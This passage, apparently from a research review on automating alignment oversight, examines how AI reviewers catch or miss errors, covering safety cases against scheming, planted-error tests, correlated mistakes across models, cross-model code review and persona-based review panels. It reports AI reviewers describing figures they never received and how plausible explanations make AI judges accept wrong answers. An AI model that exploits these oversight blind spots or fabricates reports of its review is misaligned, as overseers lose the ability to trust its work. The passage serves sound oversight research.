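An assessment can also go wrong even when every piece of evidence in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine AI agents writing ten papers, each giving some evidence that a new model is not scheming. All ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave, so if that theory is wrong, they all fail.

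Suppose, for illustration, that the developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming, and that each of the ten papers reports a result twice as likely if it is not. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming rise to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the theory the papers share is wrong, in which case their results are not evidence either way. The chance of scheming is then about 0.2 × 50%, or 10%, which is about a hundred times higher.

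A panel that reviews each paper separately might correctly find no fault in any of them if the mistake appears only when someone combines the papers. To catch it, a reviewer would have to be assigned to look for assumptions the papers share. Some shared assumptions are easy to find, such as when two papers use the same technique. Bowkis and colleagues warn that others will be unknown, and that a group of papers can depend on one another even if no two of them appear related. A developer could ask an agent to select a few key papers, but would then have to trust the agent's selection.

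### The proposed remedies

Bowkis and colleagues expect that better training for human judges, clearer interfaces and structured deliberation will help somewhat, but probably not enough. They see two leading ways to train AI agents to reliably do tasks that are hard to supervise.

One approach is to train an agent on related tasks that people can supervise and rely on its skill to carry over, which is called generalisation. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then design new ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent may learn the wrong thing. The developer can't easily discover this without a reliable way to judge the new tests.

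Scalable oversight covers methods, such as debate, that use AI to extend what people can supervise. Many of these methods divide a hard judgement into easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues object that some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy, and that existing methods have no good way to recombine answers whose uncertainties are correlated. They still consider the division useful if each smaller question is easier to judge than the original.

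### How much work has an independent check?

Carlsmith is more optimistic because he thinks much of alignment research can be checked in ways that don't depend on whether the overseer finds an argument convincing. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. For some research, they only need to see whether a number, such as a model's error rate, improved. In what he calls normal science, they can run further experiments or check the mathematics. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy and long-range forecasting, they can only think and argue. Relativity required a conceptual breakthrough, but he counts it as normal science because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

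Fields with experiments or formal proofs have a good record of settling disagreements, and Carlsmith expects AI research in such fields to be easier to evaluate. He thinks a lot of alignment research is like this. It has an advantage over biology, since researchers can inspect a model's internals and repeat experiments at computer speed.

He also thinks experiments can improve people's ability to judge the rest. Researchers could, for instance, keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other specialities can reproduce them with the model's help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI helps people find ones they had missed. Bowkis and colleagues propose similar tests, using tasks that an expert can judge and a non-expert can't.

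A method that passes these tests might still fail on questions whose answers nobody knows. When experimenters know the answers, they can reward a model for correct critiques. Otherwise they can reward it only for critiques that people find convincing, and even a model that succeeded in the tests might then give convincing critiques that are wrong. Carlsmith himself finds it hard to imagine a large team of average online workers successfully evaluating new string theory research, even if they could divide up the task and listen to AI systems debate it.

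Checks also require judgement. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even work that seems clear-cut, such as automated testing of a model for bad behaviour, involves many decisions about what to look for and how to interpret the results. The statistician's critique of the clinic report shows how much these decisions can matter. A computer can calculate the gap in missed appointments for each of the 924 ways to choose six clinics out of twelve. If gaps of five percentage points are common, the reported gap could easily be chance. But the author model could defend its report with a different test that shuffles the 40,000 individual appointments between two groups. In that test, a gap of five points would almost never occur.

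Both tests would run correctly, but they could give opposite answers, and the manager has to decide which one fits her question. A good critique could make this much easier by pointing out that she introduced reminders clinic by clinic, so the test should shuffle clinics. She can probably judge that point even if she has never heard of a t-test, because she knows how she introduced the reminders.

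The disagreement is therefore partly about how often such a translation is possible for the most important work. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that developers can build AI systems capable of expert alignment research without major conceptual advances that experiments can't test. But he accepts that combining the evidence into a safety case remains partly conceptual. Bowkis and colleagues consider that step one of the hardest to supervise, and Wentworth thinks a single property that people can't verify may be enough to make the plan fail.

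Finding out by trial is also much riskier in some cases than in others. The manager could introduce reminders at a few randomly chosen clinics and count the patients who fail to arrive. If the reminders don't work, she has lost a little money. A developer that releases a model to see whether it is safe may learn that it isn't only after it causes serious harm. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes such tasks as "unsafe to verify" because the most direct test is often the most dangerous. The developer therefore has to rely on safer, less direct evidence and on someone's judgement of what it means.

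## Tests with known errors: what AI reviewers find and miss

Researchers measure an AI reviewer's recall by planting errors in a piece of work, or by collecting work with confirmed errors, and counting how many the reviewer reports. These tests don't measure whether an overseer would understand or believe the reviewer's critiques.

### The first critique models

Saunders and colleagues trained models to critique summaries by imitating example critiques. The models' critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that human writers had added to mislead readers. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, and on most tasks they were better than smaller models at criticising their own work, even though their summaries were harder to criticise. Even so, the large models may have had relevant knowledge that they could not or did not put into a critique.

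McAleese and colleagues moved from summaries to code, paying contractors to add subtle bugs to programs that ChatGPT had written and to explain each bug as if they had just caught it in review. They asked for bugs that an existing AI critic missed at least once in three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of each altered program, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to produce critiques that would rank highly. The planted bugs gave the contractors something definite to look for. They agreed less when ranking critiques of unaltered code, and critics trained only on those rankings did much worse.

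CriticGPT caught a bug in a program that should open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". The program checked whether a file's location began with those characters, so it would also have opened files in a folder called "/safedir2".

Contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with natural errors and in more than 80% on code with planted bugs. Preferences partly reflect style, but the models also caught many more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did. The reviewers reported a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know particular code libraries or because the bugs were hard. The researchers accept that some programmers could surely outperform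 the models.

CriticGPT also invented problems and raised trivial ones much more often than the contractors did. Contractors who edited its critiques often deleted comments and less often added any. These teams caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer problems, though still more than contractors who worked without AI. The contractors could filter the critiques because they knew Python.

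Neither set of bugs was a fair sample of ChatGPT's mistakes. A person had already caught every natural error, so that set contained none of the errors people overlook. The planted bugs were meant to be ones an AI critic sometimes missed.

In a test closer to the errors that people overlook, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers that a human rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, contractors rechecked the answer with its critique, and in 24% of cases they found a problem that substantially lowered their rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, 6% received a similarly poor rating. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and its critique may have influenced the contractors.

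### Errors planted in scientific papers

More recent experiments use whole scientific papers, which are much longer than the programs in the CriticGPT tests. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, collected 9,900 AI reviews of 165 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. He put 145 errors into 55 of the papers. Some make the abstract contradict the results, for example by claiming that a program runs 2.5 times as fast when the results still give 2.25. Others reverse a trend or misdescribe a figure. The evidence against each error stayed in the paper, so a careful reader could have found the error.

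When Alharbi only asked for a review, the models reported 12.1% of the errors. Adding a one-sentence instruction to verify the paper's claims, for example by comparing the numbers in the abstract with the tables, raised this to 22.2%. The models could therefore find many errors that they did not look for by default, though they still missed 78% with the instruction.

The two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, differed greatly in what they found. With the ordinary request and no figures, Pixtral found 36% of the contradictory numbers and Qwen found 1%. Pixtral found 67% of the invalid statistical claims, such as calling a result with a p-value of 0.08 significant, and Qwen found 28%. Neither model found any reversed trends. Part of Pixtral's advantage may come from the test's design, because Pixtral also proposed the errors and judged which ones the reviews had found. Alharbi checked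 63 of those judgements by hand and agreed with 92%.

The models' scores were even less useful than their critiques. Human reviewers gave the clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 out of 10 and the clearly accepted ones 6.8. When they reviewed the papers without figures, both models gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2.

Both models were well behind the best available in August 2026, when the results appeared, so their detection rates may be a poor guide to how stronger reviewers perform. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) report much higher rates with a newer model. They had an AI model map how the claims and evidence in each of 257 published papers depend on each other. They then made 1,164 copies of the papers and planted one contradiction in each, at different distances from the main claims.

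Teo and colleagues' own review system uses Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, which reads the paper three times, first to write an outline, then to take detailed critical notes, and finally to write the review. The system produced four reviews of each altered paper, and the team counted a success if at least one review identified the contradiction. By this measure, it found more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times as many as the next best system.

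Some of this improvement came from the model. The competing systems ran on OpenAI models, and one improved considerably when Teo and colleagues switched it to Claude Sonnet 4. The three readings brought a further large gain. All the systems generally found fewer of the contradictions that were further from a main claim. This is encouraging, since errors in minor details usually matter less. But a main claim also tends to appear in several places, so a false version of it contradicts more of the paper and should be easier to notice.

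### Reviews of material that never arrived

When the models in Alharbi's study had only the text, half of their reviews described figures they had not received, although they had been instructed to write "not assessable". When they were given the figures, they gave higher scores and found fewer errors, and they never reliably checked a claim against a figure when only the figure contradicted it.

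The software around a reviewer can fail in a similar way. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, tested a program that sends one AI agent's finished work to an agent from another company. They simulated reviewers that received only part of the material but returned a normal-looking verdict with no complaints. An earlier version of the program recorded a completed review even when only 1% of the text had arrived. After fixing that fault, Xu and Chen found that the program also accepted a verdict from a reviewer that had crashed. They had to set aside 25 observations from a study in progress because they had no record of which reviewers had crashed.

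One program had these faults, but the overseer of any system could face the same problem. A report of "no problems found" looks the same whether the reviewer read the whole file or only its first page. The overseer could test for this by planting an obvious error near the end of the file.

### When the work comes with an explanation

Models that produce work for review usually explain it, and a reviewer that reads the explanation may become less critical. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about images, such as charts and medical scans. Fourteen AI judges assessed 180 proposed answers, 96 of them wrong, and saw each answer both with and without its explanation.

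When the judges saw no explanation, they rejected an average of 42.4% of the wrong answers (about 41 per judge) and 23.3% of the correct ones (about 20). When they saw a plain justification, they rejected 29.7% of the wrong answers (about 29) and 12.6% of the correct ones (about 11). Explanations that used deliberate persuasion techniques had about the same effect as plain ones.

The explanations mainly made the judges more willing to accept any answer, and did not clearly change how well they told right answers from wrong ones. The judges accepted more wrong answers but also rejected fewer correct ones, so overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would hardly notice that the judges were missing many more errors.

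The content of the explanation mattered. Empty text in the form of an explanation made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation copied from a different question made them much stricter. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw a plausible explanation. Warning the judges to be careful or having them solve the question first helped only some models, and only to a limited extent.

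These judges gave verdicts on images, and an AI reviewer that writes critiques of code might behave differently. But a similar error could have occurred with the clinic report. If the report had said that the script "removes incomplete records, as is standard practice", a reviewer that accepted this might never have asked why all the incomplete records came from clinics with reminders. Withholding the author model's explanation would avoid that risk, but a reviewer sometimes needs it to understand why the model made a choice.

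### Do different models make the same mistakes?

In fresh-context review, the reviewer doesn't see the conversation in which the author model justified its choices, but it is the same model and has learned the same things in training. Cross-model review also uses a different model, which helps more when the two models share fewer mistakes.

Counting how often two models agree is a poor way to measure this, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. Goel and colleagues correct for this with a measure called CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

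CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and each question has four options. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of the questions. Both would be wrong on 4%, and on a third of those they would pick the same wrong option. Chance agreement is therefore about 65.3%. Now suppose they are both right on 72 questions and choose the same wrong option on 10. They agree on 82%, and CAPA is (0.82 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.48. If they were still both right on 72 questions but never chose the same wrong option, they would agree on 72%, and CAPA would fall to about 0.19.

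A value of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they agree completely. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it can distinguish a confident shared mistake from a near tie.

Goel and colleagues first used CAPA to study AI judges. Nine judges graded free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model got more of the multiple-choice versions of the questions right (51% against 41%).

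Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group, so similarities between models from the same developer can't explain the trend. Harder questions explained little of it either. All of these comparisons used multiple-choice questions, and Goel and colleagues note that they have shown only correlations.

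*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, which is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on HELM, a public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and usually more options per question, it happened 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random.

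Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. A reviewer from another developer may therefore be less independent than an overseer expects.

Kim and colleagues also used models' answers as the answer key for grading other models. A grader that makes the same mistake as the model it grades marks that mistake as correct. As a result, the graders overestimated the accuracy of models that were less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company as the grader.

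Shared mistakes also limit the accuracy of a majority vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When several models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses, but the difference between 84.3% and 98.4% is important for AI review. There were very few questions that all 15 models got wrong, so a panel that reported every disagreement would usually have included the right answer, though someone would still have had to recognise it among several confident wrong ones.

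These multiple-choice results apply to AI review only indirectly. Two models that choose the same wrong answer about a statistical test will probably both accept an analysis that relies on that answer. They might still overlook different bugs in a long program, because overlooking a bug doesn't require a false belief.

### How a review can make work worse

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether having a different model review code improves it. The study used 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent competitive programming problems with hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions, then reviewed their own and each other's. The reviewer received the problem and the draft but couldn't run code. It had to return a complete program, either the original or a corrected version. Same-model and cross-model reviews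 used the same instructions.

| Author model | Reviewer | Faulty drafts repaired | Working drafts broken | Pass rate | Added cost and time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6% → 89.7% | $0.25, 74 seconds |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6% → 84.5% | $0.12, 29 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% → 91.4% | $0.16, 50 seconds |
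| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4% → 82.8% | $0.16, 32 seconds |

GPT-5.5 gained a lot even from reviewing its own drafts, which means much of the improvement didn't require a different model. Claude's review of its own drafts didn't improve them. Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude had already checked its work while drafting, since it took more than twice as long as GPT-5.5.

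The loss in the last row comes partly from arithmetic. A reviewer that rewrites work can repair only the faulty drafts and can damage only the working ones. If a share w of the drafts is faulty, the review helps only when:

w × share of faulty drafts repaired > (1 − w) × share of working drafts broken

GPT-5.5 repaired 64% of its own faulty drafts and broke 7% of its working ones. At those rates, a review breaks more drafts than it repairs when fewer than about 10% of them are faulty. Only 8.6% of Claude's drafts were faulty, so at the same rates GPT-5.5 would have repaired about six of them and broken about eight. It actually repaired three and broke 13.

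Xiang and colleagues read some of the changes by hand. Helpful reviews tended to keep the draft's structure and correct one detail, while harmful ones often replaced a sound method with a new one. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced Claude's working method for calculating a running median with one that failed the tests. The instructions may have encouraged this, because they required the reviewer to return a complete program every time but not to decide first whether the draft needed a change.

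In LeadDev's *Your AI-coding agents might need an org chart* (2026), co-author Zuodong Xiang compares this to putting a junior engineer in charge of rewriting a senior colleague's code. He advises always using a more capable model as the reviewer. That advice makes most sense when the reviewer's changes take effect automatically. Of the 16 changes by GPT-5.5 that affected whether Claude's programs passed, three fixed programs and 13 broke them. If the changes had been offered as critiques, those three could have been valuable, but someone would have had to reject the other 13.

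Using a better author model is an alternative to adding a reviewer. Claude working alone passed 91.4% of the tests, at an average of $0.23 and 86 seconds per problem. GPT-5.5 with a review by Claude passed slightly fewer, at $0.44 and 112 seconds. A reviewer is easier to justify where faults have serious consequences, or where no author model is as reliable as Claude was on these problems.

In one of the 26 repairs, Claude only removed formatting that had prevented the test software from reading GPT-5.5's program. If many of the repairs were like this, the gain would be weaker evidence that Claude can find bugs. The loss when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude was barely statistically significant, and the difference between the two cross-model arrangements was not significant. Both models could also have done better if they had been able to run the code. Suzhen Zhong, a researcher at Queen's University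 in Canada, told LeadDev that real projects are hard to reproduce in a single benchmark, since they differ in their aims, complexity and review habits.

### Fresh context or a different model?

In the programming test, the two models differed in ability as well as training. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tried to measure what a different reviewer adds, but had the same problem. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts and planted 150 errors in them. One fresh-context review by Claude matched 56 of the errors, and one review by GPT-5.4 matched 64. Both matched 35 of the same errors, so together they matched 85, or 56.7%. Two fresh-context reviews by Claude together matched 64, or 42.7%.

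Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the apparent advantage of mixing models may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. On the pieces where every review succeeded, the two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair matched 82, a difference that could be chance. Song also found no significant advantage for fresh-context review over review in the original conversation.

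The measurements are weak. Song worked alone, and nobody checked by hand whether the software had matched reports to errors correctly. It could credit a report that named the right line but described a different problem. It also compared the words in each review with a Korean answer key, although many of Claude's reviews were in English, so it may have undercounted the errors Claude found. Claude found between 29 and 56 errors across three runs, and the main comparison uses the highest count. Song discloses all of these problems, but they mean the result is only a reason to run a better experiment.

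Xu and Chen had agents from two companies review each other's answers to 20 AI-written questions about a real codebase. A Claude model judged the findings and concluded that the reviewer had raised something important in eight of the 20 cases. With so few cases, the true rate for such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%. The pilot had no list of faults, so it can't show what the reviewers missed. It also can't show whether a fresh-context review by the same model that wrote the answer would have found as much.

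### Planted errors and natural ones

Teo and colleagues also tested their system on papers that their authors had withdrawn because of a confirmed error. The reviews raised the same problem as the authors' explanation in only 16% of cases, or 26% when similar concerns also counted. By comparison, the system had found more than 70% of the contradictions planted in main claims.

The two figures are not directly comparable. Most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the review system was designed for machine learning papers. Some explanations were also vague. One author wrote only that Lemma 9 had a flaw, and a review that doubted the proof of Lemma 9 counted as a miss under the strict count. The planted errors were probably also easier to find. People who read 50 of them judged that 34% did not fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences, which could have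 helped the reviewer find them.

Planted errors are also often contradictions between parts of a work, because experimenters need errors that are certainly wrong and that a reviewer could in principle detect. Nothing in the clinic file contradicts the deletion of blank outcomes, so a reviewer has to know or suspect what a blank means at the front desk to see the fault. A test made only of contradictions would not measure that ability. The programs in the CriticGPT tests were also short, and McAleese and colleagues point out that a complex real bug may be spread over many lines and hard to explain.

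Tests with planted errors may be especially misleading when the reviewer runs on the same model as the author. Suppose a model has learned a false rule about t-tests. It will apply the rule in its own analyses, and a fresh copy will probably approve the result. But the copy may immediately notice a planted error that the model would never have made. The test would then show high recall without covering the faults that the author and reviewer share. To measure those, experimenters have to use the author model's own mistakes, as Xiang and colleagues did with programs that failed hidden tests.

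Scoring a good reviewer only against planted errors can also make it look imprecise. Song counts a correct report of an error that was already in the work as a false alarm.

Planted errors are more useful for comparing reviewers on the same material, because every reviewer faces the same list, but the order can change on real errors. The system that Teo and colleagues built came first on both kinds, but the order of the other systems on the withdrawn papers depended on how strictly the grader matched reviews to the authors' explanations.

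## Experiments on giving reviewers assigned roles

In Alharbi's experiment, adding one sentence that asked the models to verify a paper's claims nearly doubled the share of planted errors they reported. An assigned role might have a similar effect and would be easier to arrange than cross-model review, or it might change only how the critiques sound.

### What a role can change

A role can direct a reviewer's attention. If the instructions for reviewing the clinic script mention lost data, the reviewer will probably examine the line that deletes blank outcomes, which a general reviewer might skim. A role can also give a reviewer a checklist or information that other reviewers lack, such as the plan that Anthropic's compliance reviewer read. Finally, a role can change the tone of a review. A reviewer told to be harsh may describe the same faults in stronger words or start reporting trivial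 ones.

Real instructions often combine these effects. On the blog Computer Architecture Today, Karu Sankaralingam, a computer science professor, proposes three AI roles for reviewing research papers. The Guardian tries to kill the paper by finding flaws in its methods, the Synthesizer searches the literature to place the paper in its field, and the Innovator checks whether anyone has had the idea before. The Guardian's instructions focus it on methods but also set a hostile tone. If the panel did well, it would be hard to tell whether the focus or the tone was responsible. Sankaralingam published the panel's reviews of one of his own papers but didn't compare them with an ordinary AI review.

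Telling reviewers where to look could reduce a shared blind spot, since they may all miss a fault simply because none of them checks the relevant passage. Extra information could also help. For example, a reviewer with the receptionists' manual could look up what a blank outcome means.

Telling a model "you are a senior statistician" doesn't change its parameters, so the instruction adds no facts to what the model has already learned. The assigned role may prompt the model to use knowledge it would otherwise have left unused. But the role won't correct a mistake the model has learned, and may only make that mistake sound more authoritative.

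### Expert roles on questions with known answers

Most experiments on assigned roles, which researchers often call personas, test models on answering questions, not on reviewing. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 21,575 questions from 27 tasks, in subjects such as law, biology and algebra. They compared the models' accuracy with and without roles such as "expert in biology". Depending on the model and the kind of expert, the role helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks.

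In many of those successes, the role made no difference to performance. Even Llama-3.1-70B, one of the models that responded best, improved on 37% of the tasks when it played a fairly specialised expert. When Gemma-2-27B played very narrow experts, such as one in Minoan civilisation, it did worse on 22% of the tasks and better on only about half as many.

Irrelevant details could do much more damage. Telling a model its name or favourite colour lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. Luz de Araujo and colleagues deliberately measured the most harmful detail in each group, so a typical name would do less harm, and newer models may be less affected. Still, a developer who gives each reviewer on a panel a name and a personality risks lowering their accuracy for no obvious benefit.

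Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, looked at the quality of longer answers. GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open-ended questions under four conditions: no role, a general expert role, and a role chosen from a list of 38 by each of two methods. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being told which condition had produced them.

| | No role | General expert | Best-matched role |
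|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Average of all six measures | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.38 |

The answers with matched roles were longer and contained more caveats and specialist terms. Some of the gain in depth may therefore reflect length, which AI judges tend to reward. Roles helped slightly when the user wanted advice, particularly about medicine or psychology, but made explanations of concepts worse.

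If critiques change in the same way, they will look more expert but be harder for a non-expert overseer to follow, without being more accurate. More statistical vocabulary would not help the manager choose between the two remarks about the t-test.

### Roles that shift the verdict

Assigning a role to an AI reviewer can change the score it gives the same paper. *PeerCheck* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) varied the roles given to three models reviewing machine learning papers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a score of 8 about 58% more often as a PhD student than with no role, and about 54% more often as a professor. GPT-4o's largest increase was 51%, as an industry expert, while DeepSeek-V3's rate never rose by more than about 21%. An overseer who sees a high score from a model reviewing as a professor therefore can't tell how much of it comes from the role.

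The roles also changed the reviewers' vocabulary, mostly in predictable ways. As an industry expert, GPT-4o used "scalability" and "real-world" more often, and Claude shifted from "theoretical" towards "applications". The reviewers may have examined different parts of the papers, or they may only have described the same observations differently. Chen and colleagues counted words and scores, not faults, so their results can't show which.

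Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewerToo*, compared reviewer types on 1,963 submissions to the machine learning conference ICLR 2025. All the reviewers ran on the same model, gpt-oss-120b. The researchers checked how often each one matched the conference's decision to accept or reject a paper:

| Reviewer | Decisions matched |
|---|---|
| Neutral, no special emphasis | 70.6% |
| Theorist (formal arguments) | 71.9% |
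| Pedagogical (clarity) | 70.3% |
| Empiricist (experiments) | 67.6% |
| Critical (inclined to reject) | 53.6% |
| Permissive (inclined to accept) | 46.8% |
| Majority vote of all types | 75.1% |
| AI metareviewer that combines all types | 81.8% |
| Average human reviewer | 83.9% |

None of the specialist roles did much better than the neutral reviewer. When accepted and rejected papers count equally, the critical and permissive reviewers were each right about 50% of the time, about the same as chance. The critical reviewer's instructions made it strongly favour rejection, so its verdict gave almost no information about the paper.

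An AI judge nevertheless ranked the empiricist's reviews far above the neutral reviewer's. It ranked average human reviews far below both, although the human reviewers made better decisions. Reviews that look thorough and helpful to a judge evidently don't always come from better reviewers.

The combined results are more encouraging, but they don't show that the roles caused the improvement. The metareviewer also checked the reviewers' claims against the paper and a summary of related research. Sahu and colleagues didn't try combining repeated reviews by the neutral reviewer, which might have produced much of the same improvement.

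### What larger panels find

*Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (Wu, 2026) measured the effect of adding roles to a review panel. Wu used 20 computer architecture papers his group had previously submitted, because he had the human reviews for them. An AI model wrote 200 reviewer roles by combining ten specialities with 20 reviewing styles. For each paper, the software picked the roles that best matched the topic, without using any style twice. Each AI reviewer worked alone and returned five to ten comments.

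With four reviewers, the panel raised 72% of the points that human reviewers had made. This rose to 77% with seven and 85% with ten. The average number of comments per paper grew from 38 to 94, and the number that matched no human comment grew from nine to 29. Wu calls these false alarms, but some of them may be real faults that the human reviewers missed. He also counted partial matches as successes, so a stricter count would give lower percentages.

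If the reviewers' misses were independent, a panel that reached 72% with four members would reach about 96% with ten. The actual figure of 85% suggests that the roles often missed the same points. Matching roles more closely to the paper didn't seem to help, as the similarity between a paper and its best-matched reviewer had almost no correlation with recall (−0.07). Wu's experiment has no panel of identical reviewers for comparison, so the improvement from 72% to 85% could come entirely from extra attempts.

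A larger panel can also appear to benefit from every new role when only one role matters. *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (2025) reports scores for all 15 combinations of four specialist checkers, which cover correctness, security, performance and style. Single checkers scored 32.8% on average, pairs 47.7%, trios 61.2% and the full team 72.4%. But the correctness checker scored 75.9% on its own, while the other three each scored between 17% and 21%.

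The averages rise because larger teams are more likely to contain the correctness checker. It is one of the four single checkers and appears in half of the pairs, three of the four trios and the full team. The three trios that include it average about 73.6%, slightly less than it scored alone. The best pair, correctness and performance, reached 79.3%. The individual scores all correspond to whole numbers out of 29, which suggests that the test was very small and that some of these differences amount to one or two programs.

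### A panel against repeated general reviews

To find out whether roles help, researchers would have to compare a panel of, say, five roles with five reviews by one general reviewer. They would need to keep the model, documents and cost the same, and count missed faults and false alarms. No such controlled comparison appears to exist.

*The More the Better?* (Liu, 2026) comes closest to testing assigned roles. Liu starts from an Anthropic guide's advice, given without data, that models generally do better when a separate call handles each consideration. A program wrote 300 short credit memos and checked them against six requirements, for example that every mention of the applicant's income must agree. Of the resulting 1,800 items, 1,136 were correct. Liu compared one reviewer checking all six requirements with three agents on the same model checking two each. He also ran the single reviewer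 three times, so that it made as many calls as the team.

These are the results for Claude Haiku 5.5:

| Arrangement | Tokens used | Defects caught | Correct items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full review | 1× | 82.5% | 1.3% |
| Three agents, two requirements each | 2.2× | 87.7% | 2.5% |
| The same agents, with the other requirements visible | 2.3× | 85.8% | 1.3% |
| Three full reviews, counting a flag if two agree | 3× | 84.3% | 0.3% |
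| Three full reviews, counting any flag | 3× | 92.9% | 2.9% |

Dividing the work among a team of reviewers caught more defects than a single review. Running the full review three times and counting anything flagged in any run caught even more, with only slightly more false alarms. This method also caught more defects than the team on the other three models. On the two Qwen models, however, it raised many more false alarms, and the comparison is less fair because the repeated reviews used a setting that made the answers more random.

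Much of the apparent drawback of dividing the work came from agents not knowing what the others were checking. Claude Sonnet 5.5 raised no false alarms as a single reviewer and 15 as a team. Most came from an agent checking the applicant's stated income, which objected to a sentence adding a housing allowance. That sentence fell under another agent's requirement. When Liu showed each agent the other requirements, the false-alarm rate fell from 1.3% to 0.3%. The instructions for a narrow role should therefore probably describe what the other reviewers cover.

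None of Liu's agents had a persona, so his experiment tests divided attention rather than role descriptions. The repeated reviews also used more tokens than the team did, and he treats the comparison between them as exploratory. The only faults in the memos were internal contradictions, which a general reviewer can find without special knowledge. Roles might do better on a long program or an analysis with many kinds of fault.

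Li, Dam and Ahmed (2026) tested real role descriptions in *When Single Agent Is Enough*. They compared Hydra Reviewer, a system with 18 agents for aspects of code quality such as security and naming, with a single agent that received all 18 sets of instructions merged into one. Both ran on GPT-4o mini and reviewed 328 changes to Java programs. AI judges rated 55.8% of the single agent's reviews as accurate, compared with 48.6% of Hydra Reviewer's. Token use was very unequal, averaging 47,222 per change for Hydra Reviewer and 1,610 for the single agent.

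One panel review cost about as much as 29 reviews of the change by the single agent. This result suggests that a developer may get the benefit of a checklist by putting it in one set of instructions. However, the judges assessed the reviews each system wrote and didn't count the faults it missed. In a second test, a team with one specialist software tool per agent wrote fully accurate reviews more often than a single agent with all the tools (74.9% against 63.6%), but its reviews asked for a useful change less often (79.6% against 97.8%).

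Results on a benchmark of confirmed bugs also support changing one reviewer's instructions before adding more reviewers. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that instructions encouraging a reviewer to explore the surrounding code improved bug detection by up to 5.8% and raised costs by 10%. Using several agents improved detection by 4.7% and raised costs to more than five times the original.

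Even deciding what counts as equal effort is difficult. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) compares teams with and without roles after both have received the same number of verdicts from an outside evaluator. But the teams with roles did more rounds of work per verdict, because their reviewer could refuse to submit an answer. The comparison therefore controls for the amount of outside feedback but not for the amount of work.

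### Reviewers that read one another's conclusions

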